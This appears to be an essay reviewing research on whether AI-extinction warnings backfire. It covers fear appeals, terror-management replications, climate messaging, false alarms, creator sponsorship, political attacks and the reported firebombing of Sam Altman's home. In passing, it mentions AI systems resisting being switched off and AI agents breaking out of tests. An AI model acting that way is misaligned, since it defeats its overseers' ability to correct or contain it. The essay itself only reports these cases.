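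Some psychologists doubt that fear drives behaviour directly. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* discusses a theory by Baumeister and colleagues that emotions mainly help people learn from what they have just done. A driver who overtakes on a dangerous bend and gets a fright will remember not to do it again. If this is right, warnings about superintelligence are at a disadvantage, because no viewer has had a narrow escape from it. News about an AI system that broke out of a test may come closer to that experience, but it happened to somebody else and the viewer did nothing to cause it.

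The analogy between AI warnings and health warnings is weak in two other ways. AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction, so a viewer who rejects the warning isn't clearly being defensive, as a smoker who rejects a health warning is. An individual can also do almost nothing to protect themselves from a superintelligent system, whereas a smoker can reduce their risk by quitting.

AI may be an easier subject in another respect, though. Smokers have a strong motive to deny the danger, because accepting it means giving up something they enjoy and admitting they have already harmed themselves. Most people who watch a video about superintelligence would give up very little by believing it, so they might be less defensive. This would not apply to someone who works for an AI company or relies on a chatbot all day. The Harvard audience and the readers of the "Doomsday" packet became more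 alarmed, apparently without much resistance. But people who give up little by accepting a warning may also have little reason to act on it.

### Reminders of death

Trippenbach and colleagues, who found that extinction came last in their message test, have another explanation for why such warnings fail, based on terror management theory. The theory holds that people are terrified by the knowledge that they will die and protect themselves by clinging to their culture's values and their own self-esteem. They think a message as bold as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" sets off these defences, so it may attract attention at first, but most people will then dismiss it.

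*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the usual test of the theory. One group writes about how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what will happen to them as they die, while another group writes about an unrelated topic, such as dental pain. Everyone then spends a few minutes on a neutral task because, according to the theory, people first push thoughts of death out of their minds and become defensive only later. Finally, they rate the author of an essay that criticises their country. If the theory is right, those who wrote about death will like the author less.

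Even if this result were perfectly reliable, it would not show that people dismiss warnings of extinction, because the participants become defensive about their country and are never asked whether they believe a warning. One could as easily use the theory to predict that reminders of death would strengthen whatever views people already held about technology, making enthusiasts keener and worriers more worried. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite advertising research in which reminders of death made people resist change, which is closer to their point. But their message test did not measure whether anyone thought about death or became defensive, so it can't show that this mechanism caused the low scores.

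The evidence for the theory itself is in doubt. An earlier meta-analysis cited by Treger and colleagues pooled 277 experiments and found a correlation of 0.35 between reminders of death and the predicted reactions, which is a substantial effect in social psychology. But journals tend to publish experiments that work, and researchers can try several analyses and report the best one. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) examined 64 results on whether reminders of death make people follow whatever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but different corrections for selective reporting gave estimates from −0.36 to 0.15.

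Large replications avoid this problem because the researchers publish the results whatever they are. In *Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 21 American laboratories repeated one of the classic experiments with more than 2,200 people. Roughly half the labs designed the study from the published description, while the others followed instructions that drew on extensive advice from the original researchers. Neither group found the effect. Across all the labs, the difference was 0.07 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, from Bayesian Spectacles, analysed the same data in many ways, and most of the analyses counted against the theory.

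Klein and colleagues are careful not to declare the effect false. They collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election, and at least one of the original researchers had said they would not run a study about American patriotism at such a time. *Crisis conformity as affiliation defense under mortality salience*, a 2025 paper by researchers who work with the theory, reports the view of the theory's defenders that flaws in the method made the replication miss a real effect. But *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more failed replications, one with 101 people in Norway and one with 784 Americans.

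The five experiments by Treger and colleagues also found no overall effect. In the one closest to AI, which is the only one of these experiments about extinction, 47 people wrote about all human life suddenly ending, 55 about their own death, 60 about losing all their friends and family, and 41 about dental pain. People who had imagined the end of humanity did not react differently from those who had imagined dental pain. This is weak evidence, because the groups were small and the writers knew the scenario was only an exercise, but it does not support the idea that the subject of extinction provokes special defences.

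A large replication supports one part of the theory, that writing about death brings death-related thoughts to mind. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested this in 22 labs across 11 countries with more than 3,400 people. Some participants completed word fragments such as "COFF _ _", which could become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death produced more words like "coffin", especially if they did the task immediately. A warning of extinction probably makes people think about death, but it is doubtful whether those thoughts then make them defensive.

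Researchers disagree about how much of terror management theory the evidence still supports. Benjamin, Chen and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Using P-Curve to Find Evidential Value in the Terror Management Literature* that the effect exists but is much smaller than psychologists had believed. Several of the same researchers later reviewed more than 640 studies. A critical blog post, Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), suggested that this review might be the "nail in the coffin" for the theory.

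Trippenbach and colleagues also count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the films that successfully mobilised the public. The film showed Americans their own deaths in some detail, so its success counts against their use of terror management theory. They explain the exception by familiarity, since people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the terror management argument unnecessary. If reminders of death made people dismiss a message, familiarity with the weapon should have made them more likely to dismiss the film. The failed replications don't affect their separate argument that AI catastrophe is too unfamiliar to frighten people.

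### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than smoking does. Both dangers are global and partly in the future, and one person can do almost nothing to reduce either. Climate campaigners have also spent years arguing about whether gloomy messages motivate people or make them give up.

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran by far the largest test, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They asked other behavioural scientists to propose messages and exercises, and chose 11, including a gloomy message designed to arouse negative emotions. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the 11 or to a control group that read a passage of literature. Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share on social media a fact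 about how much eating less meat and dairy cuts emissions.

At the end, participants could choose to search pages of numbers for combinations with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each page they completed, up to eight, funded a real tree. This tedious task measures willingness to make an effort far better than a survey question does.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1 percentage points, more than any of the other ten. On the effortful tree-planting task, none of the 11 messages led people to complete more pages than the control group, and the gloomy one was among four that seemed to reduce the number, so it may have backfired in the strict sense. But it didn't reduce belief in climate change or support for climate policies, so the average participant did not respond to gloom by denying the problem.

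Part of the drop in tree planting may be due to the time the messages took. Those that seemed to reduce planting also took the longest to complete, and people who have already spent a while on a survey have less patience for sorting numbers. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, while five other messages now appeared to increase planting. The researchers had not planned this adjustment in advance, and they say that other kinds of behaviour, such as donating money, need separate tests. Some people may also have planted fewer trees because they felt they had already done their part by agreeing to share a fact.

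YouTube and TikTok reward videos that people share, so a gloomy video could look like a great success to the group that sponsored it even if the people who shared it became no more willing to do anything difficult. Filling in a form for ControlAI is closer to sharing a post than to sorting eight pages of numbers, so gloom may work reasonably well for that purpose. It looks less promising for recruiting volunteers or persuading people to change careers.

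The climate results are only an analogy for AI, and the audiences differ. Participants' average belief in climate change was already about 86 out of 100, whereas only about a quarter of American voters call extinction from AI likely. The messages mostly worked on people who were not climate sceptics, though a few messages strengthened belief even among people who started below 35. A video about AI would have to persuade many more people that the problem is real, and the climate results provide little evidence about whether a gloomy message helps to do that.

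Vlasceanu and colleagues also asked some people to write a letter to a member of a future generation. This increased support for climate policies by 2.6 points out of 100, the largest gain of any exercise, though it too seemed to reduce tree planting. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues instead gave American parents a letter from the future. AI's only role in this study was to write the letters, which were about the climate in 2050. Each letter described one future in which society had acted and another in which it had not. Some parents read a letter from a stranger, some read one that seemed to come from their own grown-up child, and a control group read the same information as a dry report.

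Parents who read the letters felt more empathy for people living in 2050. But their support for a package of climate policies differed from the control group's by only 0.01 and 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. They were three or four percentage points more likely to give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A letter from one's own child worked no better than a letter from a stranger.

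The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. This is close to the helplessness that critics of gloomy messages worry about. People may care more but lose hope that action will work, and the two effects could cancel out. Powdthavee and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, since they had not planned the analysis in advance.

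Another weakness is that the researchers kept only the 1,654 parents who had opened both futures, which left 659 people in the control group but only 480 in the group with letters from a child. If parents stopped reading because they found the letters silly or upsetting, those who remained can't be fairly compared with the control group, and the results leave out avoidance that a study of emotional messages should count.

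The letters didn't make parents noticeably more afraid either, so the experiment tests vivid storytelling better than it tests fear. It weakly suggests that when creators dramatise a future ruled by machines, viewers may be moved by a character and still support the same policies as before. A story mostly about disaster might also make a good outcome harder to imagine, but nobody has tested this for AI.

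### Corrections and the "backfire effect"

Psychologists also use "backfire effect" in a narrower sense that has little to do with fear. It means that correcting a false belief makes people hold it more strongly. The idea became famous after *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010), in which students read mock news articles about Iraq. Conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more likely to believe that it had them.

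Later research has mostly failed to find the effect. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 topics with more than 10,100 people. They chose topics that divide Americans by party, where a backfire seemed most likely, and found none. On average, people moved towards the facts even when these embarrassed their own side. Nyhan himself wrote in 2021 that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. He thinks the more common problem is that the improvement fades, or that people hear the false claim again from politicians and the media.

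This is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain AI to sceptics. If a viewer thinks researchers have never seen a system resist being switched off, a creator can probably tell them about the experiments without making them more stubborn. A critic can probably also correct a video that calls a laboratory test an attempted murder, without making its fans more alarmed.

But the research covers corrections of fact, and much of the disagreement over AI is about questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as whether superintelligence will escape human control. A creator who tries to change someone's belief that it won't is making an argument about the future, and some computer science professors may disagree with it. The studies by Wood and Porter give no particular reason to think that such an argument would succeed, but they do suggest that advocates needn't avoid uncomfortable facts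 for fear of hardening sceptics' views.

### False alarms

A warning that persuades people today can make them trust the speaker less later if the danger doesn't arrive. No study found so far has measured how a failed forecast about AI affects its audience. The closest good evidence is about tornado warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States where different shares of tornado warnings were false. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the share was higher, and expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher when it was one standard deviation higher. The obvious explanation is that people stop taking shelter after several false alarms.

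Tornado warnings differ from AI warnings in ways that make the comparison uncertain. People in Oklahoma get tornado warnings often and find out within an hour whether they were right. A forecast about AI may cover ten years, and by the end most viewers will have forgotten who made it. But videos stay online, opponents have good reason to remember the forecast, and a title like "AI 2027" makes the date easy to remember.

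How much trust a speaker deserves to lose depends on what they said. Suppose a viewer thinks it equally likely that a creator is right about the danger and that the sceptics are, and that the sceptics put the chance of catastrophe within ten years at one in 1,000. Ten years then pass without a catastrophe. If p is the creator's forecast, the viewer's confidence that the creator was right should now be:

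(1 − p) ÷ [(1 − p) + 0.999]

| Creator's forecast of catastrophe within ten years | Viewer's confidence in the creator after ten safe years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 95% | 5% |

If a decade passes without an AI catastrophe, a creator who put the risk at 10% loses almost no credibility, because they forecast that a safe decade was by far the most likely outcome. The same decade would more or less refute a creator who said 95%. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, whose estimate was above 10%, could therefore still be right if nothing happens, unlike someone who tells viewers that everyone is about to die.

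But real viewers won't do this calculation. Many will remember that an expert talked about the end of the world and that it didn't happen. ControlAI's claim that superintelligence *could* arrive before 2030 would still be defensible in 2031, but a viewer may well remember it as a prediction that it *would*. A creator who wants to keep an audience for ten years has good reason to say plainly that they think the date will most likely pass safely, even though this makes a poor title.

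Warnings of extinction also can't be proven right to anyone, however carefully they are worded, because nobody will be left if they come true. Everyone who judges such a warning will have seen it fail so far. Advocates can partly get around this by also making smaller predictions that can come true in public, such as that AI agents will break out of tests.

A successful warning can look like a false alarm too. For example, programmers spent years fixing date faults in computers before 2000, very little went wrong when the year began, and people still argue about how much of the work was necessary. If governments restrict superintelligence and no catastrophe follows, advocates and critics will still disagree about whether the restrictions worked or there was never any danger.

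In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that people should tolerate many false alarms when the possible harm is great enough. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people as possible heart attack cases who turn out to be fine, because sending home one person who is having a heart attack is much worse. Courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks a threat to eight billion people should be treated like a possible heart attack, so anyone who wants to dismiss it needs very strong evidence that it isn't real. He criticises a 2023 *Nature* editorial for calling talk of existential risk "fearmongering" without, in his view, anything like that evidence.

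One objection is that this reasoning would justify almost any precaution if somebody described a bad enough disaster. Price accepts this for tiny probabilities, but replies that leading researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe much higher. Sceptics would say those numbers are guesses. And while a patient with a false alarm loses only an evening, a ban on superintelligence could delay new medicines for years if the danger isn't real.

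Price's hospital example suggests one reason some false alarms do little damage. Patients who go home healthy don't usually conclude that cardiologists are frauds, because the doctor told them from the start that it might be nothing. But Price is discussing how seriously institutions should take a risk, and he offers no evidence about how audiences react to false alarms.

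## Sponsorship, political attack and violence: reported cases of backlash

People can turn against a warning years before anyone knows whether it was right. In 2026, a physicist on YouTube publicised an offer to pay her for warning about AI, industry-backed political committees attacked "doomers", and police arrested a man who had allegedly thrown a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive. These are all backlash in the everyday sense of a hostile reaction, but none is a backfire, where a message leaves its audience less worried. The firebombing looks more like the opposite of a backfire, since the authorities say the suspect had written warnings of "impending extinction".

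### Offers to creators

In September 2026, Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist who assesses scientific claims on YouTube, published a video about being offered money to warn viewers that AI could cause human extinction. The YouTuber Ben Awad and the channel House of El have given similar accounts.

*Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"* (2026), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, argues that the offer to Hossenfelder was a mistake but would have been reasonable for many other YouTubers. It attributes the offer to effective altruists, a group of philanthropists who pay for malaria nets and, in some cases, for warnings about AI. The post divides science YouTubers into "truth-tellers", who teach what others have found, and "truth-seekers", whose followers want their independent judgement. Children's programmes on American public television have long taken grants from government departments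 and company foundations that want children to learn about particular subjects, and few people object. A journalist who took money on those terms would have a problem, and Hossenfelder's followers likewise come for her judgement and pay her directly.

The distinction is useful, but it helps the sponsors less than it seems to. Viewers trust a sponsored programme about the alphabet partly because nobody disputes what it teaches. Experts do dispute whether AI could cause extinction, so a teacher who presents that claim has to decide how much weight to give each side. Sponsorship is a problem for journalists because they make the same kind of judgement. A grant to explain how a language model works would be much more like sponsoring children's television.

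Nobody knows how often creators refuse these offers. Private refusals go unrecorded, but creators have some incentive to publicize a refusal, since it gives them material for a video and some credit for independence. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that AI safety advocates have also approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who posts tips on TikTok about using AI. Unless we know how many creators were approached and how they all responded, three complaints can't show whether creators in general object to the offers.

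Some campaigns also pay creators to praise AI or oppose regulation, and one reportedly offered $5,000 for a single TikTok video. A short clip would need more than 700,000 views to be worth that much, based on Drew Spartz's estimates of advertising prices. A very popular creator could get that many views, so the price alone doesn't show that the campaign was paying for the creator's opinion rather than for access to their audience.

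Some creators turn down AI money too. Sophie and Jess, two Hollywood producers who lost their jobs early in the AI boom, now host a podcast called *Artificial Insanity* and have about 30,000 followers. In *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, an episode of Liron Shapira's show *Doom Debates*, they discuss turning down AI sponsors when they were short of money. They had a personal reason to dislike the industry, and Hossenfelder had a professional reason to guard her independence, so neither refusal is much evidence of how a creator without such a reason would respond.

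### Hank Green and his critics

Hank Green, who accepted ControlAI's sponsorship despite his doubts about extinction, said he wanted to show his viewers a range of views. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with Senator Bernie Sanders, critics of AI companies' hype and a coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His case shows that a sponsor can pay a creator to draw attention to a subject even if the creator doesn't share the sponsor's view of it. It is less clear whether viewers realized that he had doubts, since many would reasonably assume that a presenter believes what he presents.

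One critic, writing on the personal website fromjason.xyz, thinks Green helped the AI companies. The critic describes the Center for AI Safety as a billionaire-funded lobby whose aims "conveniently resemble" those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and also points out that another expert appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, warns of dangers such as mass unemployment and human rights violations but never mentions extinction.

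The same critic reports in *Zebras all the way down* (fromjason.xyz) that Green left out the word "extinction" when reading the center's 2023 statement aloud in the video *We've Lost Control of AI*. Without that word, viewers hear only that reducing the risk from AI should be a global priority, which many people who reject the extinction argument could accept. The omission makes the warning less frightening and misleads viewers about what the Nobel laureates and company heads signed.

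Green's fans did turn on him in August 2026, but for using AI to research his videos, as Randolph reported in *Scientific American* (*Hank Green AI controversy raises questions for science communicators*). A count of angry comments about "Hank Green and AI" that month would have mixed up people who disliked his warnings with people who disliked his use of the technology, and some viewers may have disliked both.

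### What a sponsorship label tells viewers

Ordinary employment may be the most open arrangement. When Leighton Woodhouse introduced his first video for the Midas Project, a group that monitors the AI industry, he told readers of his newsletter that the group employs him to make YouTube videos. Readers can then decide how much to discount what he says. One commenter was still suspicious and suggested that AI companies needed hype before selling shares to the public, though the Midas Project criticizes those companies.

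Viewers can learn from a label such as "sponsored by ControlAI" who paid for a video, but not whether the sponsor chose the topic, supplied the facts, approved the script or had no say. The same label might appear on a video by Green, who could take a sponsor's money and still voice his doubts, and on one by a creator who had to read out a finished script.

Disclosing a sponsorship could lower or raise trust. A label can make viewers more sceptical of the message by prompting them to use what they know about how others try to influence them, which advertising researchers call "persuasion knowledge". But it can also make a creator seem honest, especially if the creator explains the terms of the deal. Many people tell pollsters they want influencers to be open about sponsorship, but they may still trust a video less once they see the label.

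To separate these effects, researchers could show three groups the same segment about AI, the first with no label, the second with the sponsor's name, and the third with the name and a statement that the sponsor had not seen the script. If the third group trusted the segment more than the second, sponsors would have a practical reason to give up control over scripts. Disclosure would still be right even if it lowered trust, because viewers can't properly judge a paid warning without knowing that someone paid for it. Creators who hid a sponsor could also lose far more trust if a rival later exposed them than they would have lost by labeling the segment.

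Critics make similar complaints about money for journalists. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, in a partisan newsletter, attacks the Tarbell Center, which funds reporting on AI. It says the center pays an average of more than $7,600 per article it supports and up to $20,000 for a single story, and it calls the result a "fear factory". High spending per article doesn't show that the center tells reporters what to conclude, since investigative reporting is expensive whatever its subject. To support that accusation, a critic would need to compare funded articles with unfunded ones by the same reporters, or find grant terms that require a particular conclusion.

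### "Doomers" and super PACs

David Sacks, the White House's former adviser on AI, has blamed what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about the technology. He has also launched a super PAC, a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums to influence elections. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that other super PACs, backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump, also use the word "doomers". They accuse AI safety advocates of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic.

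The timing fits poorly with the idea that paid videos turned the public against AI. In Pew's surveys, Americans were no more concerned about AI in June 2026 than in the summer of 2023, two years before the main creator programmes began. Sacks could blame the open letters of 2023 instead, but ChatGPT became popular in the same months and could also explain the concern.

The accusation about Anthropic has a factual basis. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's most important donors, were early investors in the company. Anthropic says every AI company, including itself, needs closer scrutiny. An investment gives donors a possible motive, but it doesn't show that the laws their grantees want would benefit Anthropic. Compulsory safety tests might benefit it if large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. A ban on superintelligence would stop Anthropic from building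 its most ambitious future products, so a self-interested investor would have little reason to fund advocacy for one.

Opponents have also criticized ControlAI's part in writing laws. Ji (2026) is titled *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, but a correction in the text explains that ControlAI wrote a British bill and only gave input on the American one. Ji also complains that neither sponsor's press materials mentioned ControlAI's role, though he acknowledges that the British sponsor, Alex Sobel, thanked the group in the House of Commons. Campaign groups often help draft bills, but the complaint about openness is fair, and it applies to politicians for the same reason it applies to creators.

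Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy says that, with so much money on both sides, policymakers now treat AI safety as a position to "lean into" or, like the Trump administration, to push back against. If she is right, a law protecting people from biased hiring systems, which has nothing to do with extinction, could lose votes because it sounds like something doomers would want. Her view is a reasonable hypothesis based on close experience of policy work, not on a count of votes or failed bills.

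But the issue hasn't divided people strictly by party. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute notes that Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Sanders all endorsed a declaration calling for keeping humans in charge and making AI companies accountable. They don't all fear extinction, and they could easily split over a ban even though they agree on accountability.

AI has gained political attention despite the attacks. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that the salience of AI rose as much in one week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic as in the whole previous year. Even then, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. The same post says that Representative Greg Casar, who worked with Sanders on the American bill, became worried about extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.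 Casar became a sponsor of a ban in the same month that warnings about AI drew angry newsletters.

### Whether extinction talk helps the companies

Many critics on the left also distrust the money behind AI warnings, but they think the warnings benefit AI companies. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories about escaped AI agents and the end of civilisation win press coverage and impress investors. On this view, a company that says its product might destroy the world is also claiming that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, describes a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". She adds that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. His short time there is relevant to how much inside knowledge he had, but much less so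 to whether his argument is sound.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) focuses more on where resources go. People who accept the extinction scenario tend to think it far outweighs every other problem, and large donors have acted on that belief. AlgorithmWatch cites OpenAI's grants for research on controlling superhuman systems and the $336 million that Moskovitz's philanthropy, then called Open Philanthropy, directed to AI safety research. This money paid for research, some of which could also make existing systems safer. The sums don't show how much anyone spent on frightening the public, or that the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination or privacy.

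thezvi replies that the companies don't act as if warnings help them. If they wanted their staff to talk about extinction, they would let them, but worried employees keep resigning in order to speak. Robert O'Callahan, for example, left Google because he thought AI was already advancing too fast and didn't want to help make faster chips for it. Palisade Research also released interviews about existential risk with people from the laboratories. According to thezvi, such interviews usually come from former employees because companies, especially Anthropic, discourage current ones from taking part.

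This is decent evidence against a coordinated marketing campaign. It is weaker evidence against the idea that companies benefit anyway, since the 100 million people who read about a resignation also hear how powerful the company's technology might be. The shortage of current employees could also simply be because people who stay are less worried than people who leave.

OpenAI's behaviour doesn't fit either account perfectly. Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but OpenAI backs political committees that attack people who repeat that warning. Doing both could make sense for a company that gains from being thought powerful but loses from strict rules. Such a company would benefit from vague talk about future danger but not from a campaign for a ban, so critics need to say which kind of warning they mean.

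Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee behind the "AI 2027" scenario, rejects the claim that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he agrees with part of the criticism and worries that many people in AI safety are "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them.

Whichever side is right about the motives, a profitable warning can still be true. If investors like to hear about superintelligence, that explains why claims about it spread, but it isn't evidence about whether superintelligence would escape human control.

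### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It briefly set a security gate on fire before guards put the fire out, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later.

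Prosecutors say he went there to burn the building down. In their account, reported in HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home*, he tried to break the glass doors with a chair and was carrying incendiary devices, kerosene, a lighter and a document whose first part was titled "Your Last Warning". Officials say the document contained threats against Altman and executives at other AI companies. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) quotes a passage in which the writer says he must "lead by example" if he is going to advise others to kill.

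The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) filed a complaint on 13 April charging the defendant with possession of an unregistered firearm and attempted destruction of property with explosives. The firearm charge probably refers to the incendiary devices, because federal law counts a firebomb as a firearm and the list of what police found on him doesn't include a gun. Some news reports nevertheless describe the charge as possession of a gun. The federal charges don't include attempted murder, although the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says he allegedly travelled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company.

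California did charge him with two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 5 May, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). The prosecution and defence agree on where he was but dispute nearly everything else.

| Question | Prosecutors and police | Defence |
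|---|---|---|
| What was the act? | An attempt to kill Altman and a guard | A property crime at most |
| What was his state of mind? | He planned and targeted the attack | He was in acute psychosis |
| What do his views on AI explain? | He hated AI and threatened its executives | He had publicly supported peaceful measures |

His lawyer, Diamond Ward, accused prosecutors of exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness to win a billionaire's favour, according to El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026). District Attorney Brooke Jenkins replied that she would have done the same for any San Francisco resident. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) quotes her calling the act "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life".

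The court heard on 8 July that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of going to trial. Ward said the defence was not pursuing this for the moment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) adds that he was receiving treatment and that a judge had set 19 August for a preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. People who argued about his motives in the spring were therefore relying on accusations that no court had yet tested.

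### Blame and the advocates' answer

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers", but Altman suggested that a critical profile of him, published that week in *The New Yorker*, had been an influence. Altman also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", which makes it harder to treat everyone who expresses such fear as an extremist.

Lehane's explanation has some support, because the suspect had evidently come across the extinction argument and taken it seriously. A Substack account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the phrase "impending extinction" could have come from many warnings about AI. PauseAI said the suspect had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None contained an explicit call for violence, though one was "ambiguous"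 enough for someone to flag it.

That doesn't show that the argument caused the attack. A person who is becoming ill may look for a subject that matches his fear, and he might have fixed on another if AI had not been in the news. Sponsored videos probably didn't introduce him to AI risk, since he joined the forum in about 2024 and most of the creator programmes started later, but the videos could still have reinforced what he believed. To find out, investigators would need to know what he watched and read, in what order, and how his health changed over the same months.

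Advocacy groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind have no place" in the debate. In late 2025, before the attack, Stop AI, a group that blocks the doors of OpenAI's offices in protest, had expelled a cofounder after a violent argument. When he disappeared, the group warned the police and OpenAI that he might attack the company. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack followed.

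Critics think condemning violence is not enough when the message gives people a reason for it. In a debate announced in Shapira's *Watch the Eliezer Yudkowsky vs. Secret AI Lab Director Debate*, an anonymous opponent told Yudkowsky that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" could incite unstable people to harm researchers and their families. Yudkowsky replied that the risk of extinction was too high to stay silent.

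A listener who believes that a few named executives are about to kill everyone could conclude that hurting them is self-defence, especially if the speaker claims certainty and offers nothing useful to do. But if advocates had to stay silent whenever an unstable person might misuse a warning, nobody could warn the public about any deadly danger with identifiable people behind it. Advocates can reduce the risk without hiding their views by stating their uncertainty, not presenting individual executives as murderers, giving people lawful ways to act, and explaining that attacking one company's chief executive would not stop its competitors.

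The experiments on AI warnings are too small to measure the risk that a warning leads to violence. If a warning pushed one person in ten million towards violence, a study with 10,800 participants, the number in Hoes and Gilardi's study, would have less than one chance in 900 of including such a person. Yet a campaign that reaches tens of millions of people might produce several such cases. A single arrest doesn't establish the rate either, because it is compatible with both one in ten million and zero.
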